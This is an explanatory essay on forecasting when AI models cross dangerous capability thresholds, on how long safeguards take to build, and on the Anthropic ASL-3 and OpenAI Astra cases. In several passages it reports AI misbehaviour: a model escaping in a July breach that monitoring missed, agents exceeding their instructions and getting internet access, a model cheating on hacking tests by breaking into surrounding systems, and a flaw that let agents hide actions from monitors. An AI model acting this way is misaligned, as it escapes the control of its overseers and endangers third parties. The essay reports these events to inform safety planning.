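A weather forecaster who predicts Thursday's temperature on Monday knows that the lead time is three days. AI forecasters usually predict *when* something will happen, so they do not know their lead time. Someone who expects a model to cross a threshold in three years may be eight months away from it. Even with a perfect curve of skill against lead time, this forecaster would read off the skill at three years instead of eight months. Questions with a deadline, such as "Will any model do X by the end of 2027?",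 avoid this problem because they have a known lead time, and people can score the answers.

Few such questions have reached their resolution dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. The best-known expert surveys cover events that may be decades off. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Reframing the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. These shifts don't measure forecast accuracy, but a median that can move 13 years in one year is little help in deciding whether to start a two-year project.

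Predictions about the coming year are easier to check. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many specific predictions for the rest of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored it with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means half that pace. On the quantitative measures, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

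At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress expected in six months would take a little over nine. That is a decent forecast for a lead time of at most nine months, but the group that made the forecast also graded it, and the result depends on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while the median individual prediction was at 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain why they prefer the lower figures. All the predictions came from one scenario written at one time, so together they provide roughly one point on a curve of forecast skill against lead time.

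Another forecaster overestimated AI progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast that year. One sign would have been models with an eight-hour "time horizon" by August. A model's time horizon, a measure developed by METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Models did not reach eight hours by August, although the horizon was growing about 50% faster than its historical rate.

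### Extrapolating a trend

METR's time horizons are probably the most widely used basis for extrapolation. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that put the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months. METR's original report had mentioned a possible speed-up since 2024, but only six data points supported it, and most people quoted the seven-month figure.

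An error in the estimated doubling time matters more the further ahead someone forecasts. Suppose a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is three and a half. After six months, the actual horizon is 1.8 times the predicted one. After a year it is 3.3 times, and after two years about 11 times. Calculating these ratios is one way to get an error curve without waiting for many outcomes, though it includes only the error from a wrong growth rate and assumes that growth is otherwise smooth.

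The choice of trend can greatly affect timing. Suppose a model will become dangerous when its horizon has doubled four more times. The slower trend puts this 28 months away and the faster one 14 months away. A developer who trusts the slower trend and needs twelve months to build a safeguard would start work in month 16. If the faster trend is correct, the model would have become dangerous two months earlier.

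METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, which METR had treated as known exactly. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, which at the recent pace would shift the date when a model reaches a given horizon by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

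A forecaster still has to say what time horizon corresponds to the ability that matters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe this as a huge weakness of their earlier method. They wanted to predict an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up for coding, but it was unclear what time horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about whether the trend would keep its pace or accelerate, which led to very different dates. Lifland et al. now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict but requires data that is harder to collect.

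Different abilities can also follow different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change in the pace of progress around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Three of its four measures showed acceleration. The fourth, an index built from unusual machine-learning tasks, followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on. A forecast that applied the general acceleration to that ability would have been wrong, and a dangerous ability could follow either pattern.

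### Scaling laws and the break in pretraining loss

Scaling laws look like the most promising basis for prediction because they are formulas fitted to many training runs. They relate the computing power and data used in training to the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The formulas predict diminishing returns. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the loss that training can still remove, three increases take that removable loss from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51.

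In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a history of the pretraining loss of the company's models, mainly to support shared limits on development. The paper also gave outsiders a rare chance to check how well a forecast from the trend would have done. Its data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

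A forecast made in February by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong by November, because those nine months brought as much improvement as the old rate would have brought in more than five years. The exact size of the speedup is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that a change in how the models split text into pieces may be a problem, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

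If the break is real, what happens next depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a mundane one: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then two years of research and unused computing power produced gains all at once. In that case, the steep fall is a catch-up that will end when the backlog runs out. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the loss could keep falling at this rate or faster. gw does not claim to be certain, only that METR should have considered the catch-up explanation as the default. That seems reasonable, and 13 data points from one company can't rule it out.

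It is also unclear how closely the loss tracks what models can do. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved enormously. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan makes the same point about what the loss leaves out. In 2026, by contrast, Techkoll reports that the break in the loss was not matched by a break in either of two broad capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason, an ability that raises scores on the indices but that the loss does not measure.

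Loss stayed flat while capabilities sped up, and loss later sped up while the capability indices kept to their trend. A developer can probably use a scaling law to predict its next model's loss some months ahead if its methods don't change much. Predicting from that loss whether the finished model will help someone build a weapon requires a second forecast, and forecasts of that kind have hardly any track record.

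### The revisions of November 2026

The forecasts that drew the most attention in late 2026 came from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

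Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

That looks like a bad miss at a lead time of three months, and Lifland and colleagues treat it as one, but the 1.7 is an estimate that may be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and if the true figure is near 1.3, the August model missed by much less.

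Lifland and colleagues then estimated a new date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but the methods draw on much of the same evidence from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than if each used separate data.

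In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist questions the cause of the acceleration by looking at each company separately on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If both companies had the same one-off speed-up at different times, AI's help with research need not explain Anthropic's. The data for individual companies are sparse, as nostalgebraist says, but a one-off speed-up would make continued acceleration much less likely and the August forecast seem more reasonable.

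Like the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Sentinel revised its forecast, changing its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

### Whether the forecasts are getting sharper

The case for waiting depends on forecasts getting sharper as the event approaches. These revisions show forecasts moving, which can happen without their getting sharper. A forecast of a date has a centre, such as its median, and a spread, which shows how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone who goes from "2031, give or take four years" to "2028, give or take four years" has moved the centre without becoming more certain.

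In Millner and Heyen's model, a forecaster can predict how much new evidence will narrow a forecast, but not whether it will move the forecast earlier or later. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a date has a standard deviation of four years, and a new piece of evidence has a typical error of three years. Precision is one divided by the variance, and precisions add, so the new precision is 1/16 + 1/9 = 25/144. The new standard deviation is therefore 12/5, or 2.4 years. It is the same whichever date the evidence indicates, so the forecaster can calculate it in advance. The centre of the forecast moves 64% of the way towards the date the evidence indicates, and nobody can predict the direction of that move.

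This narrowing depends on knowing how reliable the evidence is. New evidence narrows a calibrated forecast on average, but a surprise can widen it. Suppose someone gives 96% to a "steady" account, in which the event is six years away, and 4% to a "fast" account, in which it is two years away, with a standard deviation of one year in each. The overall standard deviation is about 1.3 years. Then something happens that is 24 times as likely under the fast account as under the steady one. The two accounts are now equally likely, the average date is about two years closer, and the standard deviation has grown to about 2.2 years. November 2026 may have been such a case for people who had thought fast progress unlikely.

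Calibrated forecasts also shouldn't drift predictably. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts that the forecaster might make next month, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average is 40%, the forecaster already has reason to say 40% today.

The *direction* of the next change can still be fairly predictable. Suppose the probability of an event is 10%, and by next quarter it will either have fallen to 5% (a 90% chance) or have jumped to 55% (a 10% chance). The average is still 10%, but the forecaster will usually revise down by a little and occasionally up by a lot. Forecast dates should also slip later as long as the event hasn't happened. If an event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, its average date is five years away. If a year passes without it, the average becomes five and a half years from the original starting point. A run of revisions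 towards earlier dates therefore means that evidence has more than offset this drift.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Updates in August and November also moved forecasts earlier, slightly in August and by much more in November. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this run is weak evidence that the group was biased towards late dates. The three updates also did not all concern the same milestone. The scoring of *AI 2027* in February had pointed the other way, towards a transition that would start in late 2027 and could last until mid-2029, later than in the scenario.

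A longer record is more informative. Sarma and colleagues find that over five years, surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. It does somewhat, but people who answer surveys and people who trade on prediction markets read about the same new models, so when many of them change their forecasts in the same month, they may all be reacting to one surprising release. Forecasters who change their minds dramatically also get more attention than those who don't.

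The five-year run suggests that long-range forecasts were too late, but that doesn't justify taking a few years off every estimate now. Shorter-range forecasts of fast progress in 2025 turned out too early, and moving them earlier to correct for a supposed bias towards late dates would have made them worse. A developer can reasonably widen its own range if a history of revisions shows that forecasts are unstable. But the revisions can't show how far away the event now is, because no forecast of it has yet been checked against an outcome.

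### Events that happen only once

AI models can cross a particular threshold for the first time only once, so the hit rate at each lead time will be either 0 or 1. One case is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance a year ahead, another gave 60%, and the event happened. The second gets the better score, but the first may still have been perfectly calibrated, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

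The forecast can also affect the event. A company that believes a dangerous model is a year away may slow down, which would delay the model. Lifland and colleagues deal with this by assuming no substantial slowdown. That assumption makes the forecast clearer, but nobody can score the forecast if a slowdown happens.

Forecasters can build a curve of skill against lead time for similar things that happen more often, by predicting benchmark scores, time horizons, the loss of the next model, or when a less advanced developer will match an ability that a leading one already has. They can also test a method on past data, giving it only what was available at an earlier date and measuring its errors six, twelve and twenty-four months later. This is quick, but the tester already knows the outcomes and may favour a method that happens to fit them.

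Such collections contain less information than their size suggests because the forecasts' errors are correlated. If the errors of n forecasts have an average pairwise correlation of r, the forecasts estimate the average error as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts would. Twenty benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. If reasoning models arrive and beat expectations on nearly every benchmark in the same year, the forecaster has seen roughly one surprise rather than many independent ones. Errors in forecasts of the same hurricane are also correlated, but each season provides new storms on which to test forecasts.

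Forecast skill is hardest to measure at long lead times. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models get nearly everything right. After that, the benchmark cannot distinguish a good three-year forecast from a mediocre one. They recommend using tests that add new questions every month and watching several indicators closely instead of relying on annual assessments. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so forecasts about them are also becoming harder to score.

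Even a good proxy benchmark measures a dangerous capability only indirectly. Predicting when a model could help a novice make a biological weapon requires predicting both general progress and how that progress translates into this one ability. The errors in these two predictions will usually add up, though they could cancel out. The skill of benchmark forecasts is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the skill of forecasts about dangerous capabilities at the same lead time.

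That limit does not look high for forecasts made a year ahead. The most widely quoted trend in the field would have been wrong by a factor of about three, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress by a third or more over a shorter period. For a safeguard that takes a year to build, a developer is probably closer to the top row of the invented table than the bottom one, and should rely more on its view of the base rate and the cost than on the latest forecast.

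## How long safeguards take to build, and what happened when triggers fired

To decide when to start work on a safeguard, a developer has to estimate when a model will reach the capability threshold and how long the safeguard will take to build. Forecasters have concentrated on the first estimate. The second should be easier because the developer builds the safeguard itself, but companies have published few dates that outsiders could use to estimate it.

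### The parts of build time

Build time starts with research into whether a safeguard can work at all. Developers then build the safeguard and test it by having people or other AI models try to defeat it. Next, they roll it out to every product, research cluster and team it has to cover. Finally, someone with the authority has to approve it as good enough.

Suppose a safeguard needs two months of research, three of construction, two of testing, a month and a half of rollout and two weeks for approval. Done one after another, these steps take nine months. Teams can save time by overlapping some of them, such as preparing the rollout while others test a prototype. But if there is an even chance that testers break the first version and the builders need another three months to fix it, the average time without overlap rises to ten and a half months.

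Spending more money shortens construction and rollout more reliably than it shortens research. A company can hire engineers, but it cannot buy a solution to an open problem by a given date. Karnofsky gave this warning about building models that reliably refuse. Conditional commitments may help with hiring. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, reports that companies with such policies put more people on security and safety than they otherwise would, because their leaders realise that this work could one day hold up the next model.

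### How long real safeguards have taken

A **misuse classifier** is a program, usually an AI model itself, that reads users' requests and a model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The best-documented case is Anthropic's. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it was building for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger protections its policy required once a model reached certain capability thresholds. The plan had four layers: vetting of users who need looser limits, classifiers that filter conversations in real time, slower, more thorough checks afterwards, and a team to patch newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025, a little over seven months later.

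The safeguards took at least seven months to build, because work was already under way in October. They probably took no more than 20 months, the time between Anthropic publishing its first policy in September 2023 and the activation.

Improving a working safeguard is faster than building a new one. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it reports strengthening its cyber safeguards at each launch since. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. Classifiers outside the model have to catch the forbidden requests that the model doesn't refuse.

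**Monitoring of agents.** AI agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI already monitored its riskiest training runs and its internal coding agents. It extended this monitoring within weeks of a July security breach involving some of its other models. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

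The new system begins with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

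OpenAI spent those few weeks mostly on rollout, because it had done much of the research and construction earlier. The safeguard had failed at that same stage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's existing monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

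A fast rollout can also leave gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

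**Securing model weights** takes longer because it changes how everyone in a company works. Anthropic's 2024 plan included buying laptops directly from vetted manufacturers, allowing only approved software to run on them, requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and rebuilding research tools so that staff rarely need it. Many of these measures were already in place at the time. A small company starts with fewer of them. Painter recounts a conversation with someone who thought that meeting the requirements might mean halting a 30-person team's work and reassigning everyone to security.

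Many company policies borrow their security levels from RAND's report on securing model weights. The third of RAND's five levels should deter hacking groups without state backing. The fifth should withstand the most capable states, and RAND found that a company cannot currently achieve it alone. Painter mentions a debate over whether the fifth level is possible at all, or how long a company could withstand a determined state. A developer cannot estimate how many months such a safeguard will take. If its commitment requires that level, it must first get a government involved, and it does not control how long that takes.

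**Government response capacity.** Governments can be slow to build safeguards because they often need approval first. An agency may need a new law before it can order a company to shut a model down, and only then can it hire staff, write procedures and practise them. In August 2026, after the summer's security incidents, US lawmakers were still campaigning for an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office posted. The raters in Mengesha and colleagues' exercise thought governments could seldom use a capability in time unless they had already prepared it. It seems safer to plan for this preparation to take years rather than months, although this is a guess.

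### The latest safe start

A developer that knows how long a safeguard takes to build, and has a forecast of when it will be needed, can calculate the latest start date that leaves an acceptable chance of finishing in time.

As before, T is the date of the crossing and B is the build time. Assume that the forecast for T is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If work starts at time s, the safeguard is ready at s + B, and it is late if T comes before then. In a bell curve, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations before the mean. To keep the chance of being late at 10%, the developer therefore needs s + B = μ − 1.28σ, which gives

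latest safe start = μ − B − 1.28σ

Suppose the forecast is centred on month 18 and the build time is nine months. Without uncertainty, the developer could start at month 9. With a standard deviation of six months, it needs a margin of 1.28 × 6 = 7.7 months and has to start at month 1.3.

| Standard deviation of forecast | Margin | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 months | Month 5.2 |
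| 6 months | 7.7 months | Month 1.3 |
| 12 months | 15.4 months | About 6 months ago |

A vaguer forecast is a reason to start building safeguards earlier, even if the expected date stays the same. But people often argue against spending money on them until the date is clearer.

The last row needs a correction because a bell curve centred 18 months ahead with a standard deviation of 12 months implies a 7% chance that a model has already crossed the threshold. If the developer knows that none has, it can rule out those cases, and the latest safe start moves later, to about three months ago. The developer can start today and accept a 17% chance that the safeguards will be late, or look for a way to build them faster.

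The tolerated chance of being late, q, should depend on how bad it is to be late compared with early, much as the threshold for acting does in the cost-loss rule. Let c be the burden of having the safeguard for a month before anyone needs it, including computing, salaries and annoyance to users, and let ℓ be the harm from a month without it after the crossing. Finishing a month earlier adds c if the crossing has not happened by then, which has probability 1 − q, and avoids ℓ if it has. The two balance when qℓ = (1 − q)c, so q = c/(c + ℓ). Tolerating a 10% chance makes sense if a month late is nine times as bad as a month early. If it is 99 times as bad, q falls to 1%, the margin rises to 2.33 standard deviations, and the developer in the middle row should have started five months ago.

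A developer that is certain to halt when its safeguards are late can use a smaller ℓ, because late safeguards then only delay the model. If it might not halt, it should use the larger figure.

Uncertainty about the build time also matters. In the middle row, a 50% chance that repairs add three months moves the latest safe start from month 1.3 to about two weeks ago. Anthropic's safeguards took somewhere between seven and 20 months. With the same forecast, a seven-month build could start as late as month 3.3, while a 20-month build should have started almost ten months ago. That 13-month gap is larger than the effect of doubling the forecast's standard deviation from six months to 12. Companies could narrow the gap by recording when they start and finish each safeguard, which is much easier than predicting AI progress.

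The bell curve is also an assumption, and it treats a crossing six months earlier than expected as exactly as likely as one six months later. In August 2026, some forecasters gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that they then estimated had happened by November. They would have needed a larger margin on the early side.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 activation, May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4 showed too much improvement in tests for the company to do the same, so it acted as a precaution.

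Anthropic's deployment safeguards included classifiers to detect conversations about making such weapons. For security, it tightened protection of the model's weights, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its servers, so that a thief would need longer to copy them.

Anthropic did not publish a total cost. The version tested in its 2025 paper on the classifier method, *Constitutional Classifiers*, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and caused it to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. The company also spent at least seven months of staff time on building and testing.

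The public never had access to Opus 4 without the deployment safeguards, because Anthropic began building them long before it had the test results. If it had waited for the results, even a seven-month build would have lasted until about the end of the year, and Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or release it with weaker protection.

The security safeguards are harder to judge. On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to narrow what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, and the amendment extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and most of the standard stayed the same. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's security on 22 May would have met the earlier version.

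Nobody has shown that Opus 4 itself had crossed the threshold, so the warning may have been a false alarm about that model. The absence of an attack is only weak evidence that it was, because attacks are rare and the safeguards might have prevented one.

Anthropic released later top models under the same standard, so it would have needed to build these safeguards soon in any case. If some model crossed the threshold six months after Opus 4, acting too early meant six months of extra computing and mistaken refusals, but the work of building the safeguards was not wasted. Acting on a warning would be a bigger mistake if the danger never came, or came in a form that the classifiers could not recognise.

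### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI based its warning about Astra on internal tests and expert assessments of the model itself. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

OpenAI responded by isolating Astra's test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, strengthening protection of its weights, and monitoring all of its work as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

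On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also slowed its training. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause followed the July breach, so the Astra result did not cause all of the slowdown. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after the announcement about Astra.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Working with human experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser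 and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave businesses access first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

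### What the Astra response cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to updating it) adds roughly 20% to the computing which that inference uses, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, so if that took up half of a company's computing, the overhead would be 10% of the total. Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine" is therefore an overstatement.

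Monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, so a company that starts a year too early diverts computing power from research for that extra year. Classifiers and security upgrades are different, because much of their expense comes from building them.

Delay may have cost more. OpenAI writes that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure.

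OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accepted that limits on Astra's cyber abilities would stop some agencies and businesses from finding flaws in their own systems. This is a drawback for a cyber safeguard, because attackers can still exploit the flaws that defenders miss.

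OpenAI also risked losing ground to competitors. In mid-August, Anthropic stated that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies might therefore release models on different schedules just as both were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents involving its agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

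### Whether Astra's safeguards were ready

OpenAI had to protect against both people misusing Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised harmful actions. The safeguards against misuse were probably ready by the release date. The company had been improving them for six months, delayed parts of the release to finish them, and kept the most dangerous abilities from most users. OpenAI itself judged that these safeguards were good enough.

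The safeguards on development were late. Astra already existed when the tests showed cause for alarm, and OpenAI had been training it in environments it then decided were not secure enough. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, complains that the leading AI developers had warned everyone else for more than a year that safeguards were needed but had not built them. His complaint fits the research environments fairly well, but it is too sweeping given the work on misuse.

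The results on the model's own behaviour looked reassuring. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. With its usual protections off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But a model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently elsewhere, so OpenAI also relied on monitoring. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), citing the technical document published with the model, reports that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's monitors also look at actions and internal activity, but one of their sources of evidence had become weaker as the model became more dangerous.

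### The September pause

Less than a month after restarting its largest run, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had also been reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) counted this as the second halt in three months and reported that OpenAI expected to need more (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

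OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean that training had stopped several days before the announcement. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about, and the company fixed them. It also barred the training environments from the internet.

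The September incident is a reason for caution about the short timetable in August. OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening its research environments and had judged them secure enough to restart a large run. The incident and the newly discovered flaws suggest that it approved them too soon, or at least before testing had finished. If the work that continued until October counts as part of the same safeguard, it took closer to three months than one to build, counting from the July breach. The incident did not necessarily involve Astra, and no developer finds every flaw before it starts using a system. But a company that decides for itself when a safeguard is finished can report a short build time by setting a low standard.

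The next release gives some evidence that OpenAI enforced its standard. On 28 September the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the new version had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

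### Whether the Astra warning was a false alarm

The August warning was correct by OpenAI's own definition, since further tests confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. But it was a weak test of forecasting. OpenAI was judging a model it could already examine, so the lead time was close to zero.

It is less clear how much harm the safeguards prevented. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Muncaster that openly available models already had similar abilities and that criminals were using them. If so, restricting Astra would do little to stop attackers and would make defenders' work harder. Astra's results against hardened systems give some reason to doubt that those models matched it in August, though the objection would become stronger as they improved. The objection does not apply to the safeguards against Astra's own unauthorised actions, which protect people whatever other models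 exist.

OpenAI had an earlier warning that gave it useful lead time. It released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February, about six months before it found that Astra might be Critical. If it had started then on everything a Critical model would require, it would have had ample time to extend the monitoring and probably enough to secure the research environments, but a safeguard that took nine months to build would still have been three months late.

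## Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

In February 2026 OpenAI could have started on the security a Critical model would need, or waited to see how capable its next models were and risked having to rush the work. The cost-loss rule doesn't cover this choice, because it applies to someone who has one forecast and must decide based on it. If a better forecast is coming, a developer may be better off waiting even when the probability of harm is already above its cost-loss ratio.

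### The rule for two forecasts

Jewson and colleagues extended the cost-loss rule to this situation. In their example, someone has organised an event for Saturday and can cancel it on Thursday or on Friday. Cancelling on Thursday is cheaper, but Friday's forecast is better. Not cancelling leads to the largest loss if the weather is bad.

Let C2 be the cost of acting now, C1 the cost of acting after the next forecast, and L the loss if the event happens without protection, with C2 < C1 < L. We find the cost of waiting by starting with the later decision. After the next forecast only one decision remains, so the ordinary rule applies, and the organiser should act if the new probability is above C1/L.

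Today nobody knows what the new probability will be, but the organiser can estimate the chance that it will be above C1/L. Call this chance p′. In those cases the organiser acts and pays C1. In the remaining cases, which have a chance of 1 − p′, the organiser does nothing and loses L if the event happens anyway. Let q be the chance of the event in those cases. The average cost of waiting is then

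p′C1 + (1 − p′)qL

and the organiser should act now if C2 is less than this. (The first equation in the preprint has lost a minus sign, but the derivation around it leads to this rule.)

For an AI developer, acting means starting work on a safeguard. Starting late can cost more because the developer has to hire contractors at short notice or pause research during the work, as OpenAI did with Astra.

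### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 if the developer starts now and 20 if it starts after the next forecast. Without the safeguard, there is a 15% chance of a loss of 100, according to today's forecast. The next forecast, perhaps made after tests on a new model, has a one in four chance of being 45% and a three in four chance of being 5%. The weighted average of these is 15%, as it must be if today's forecast is calibrated.

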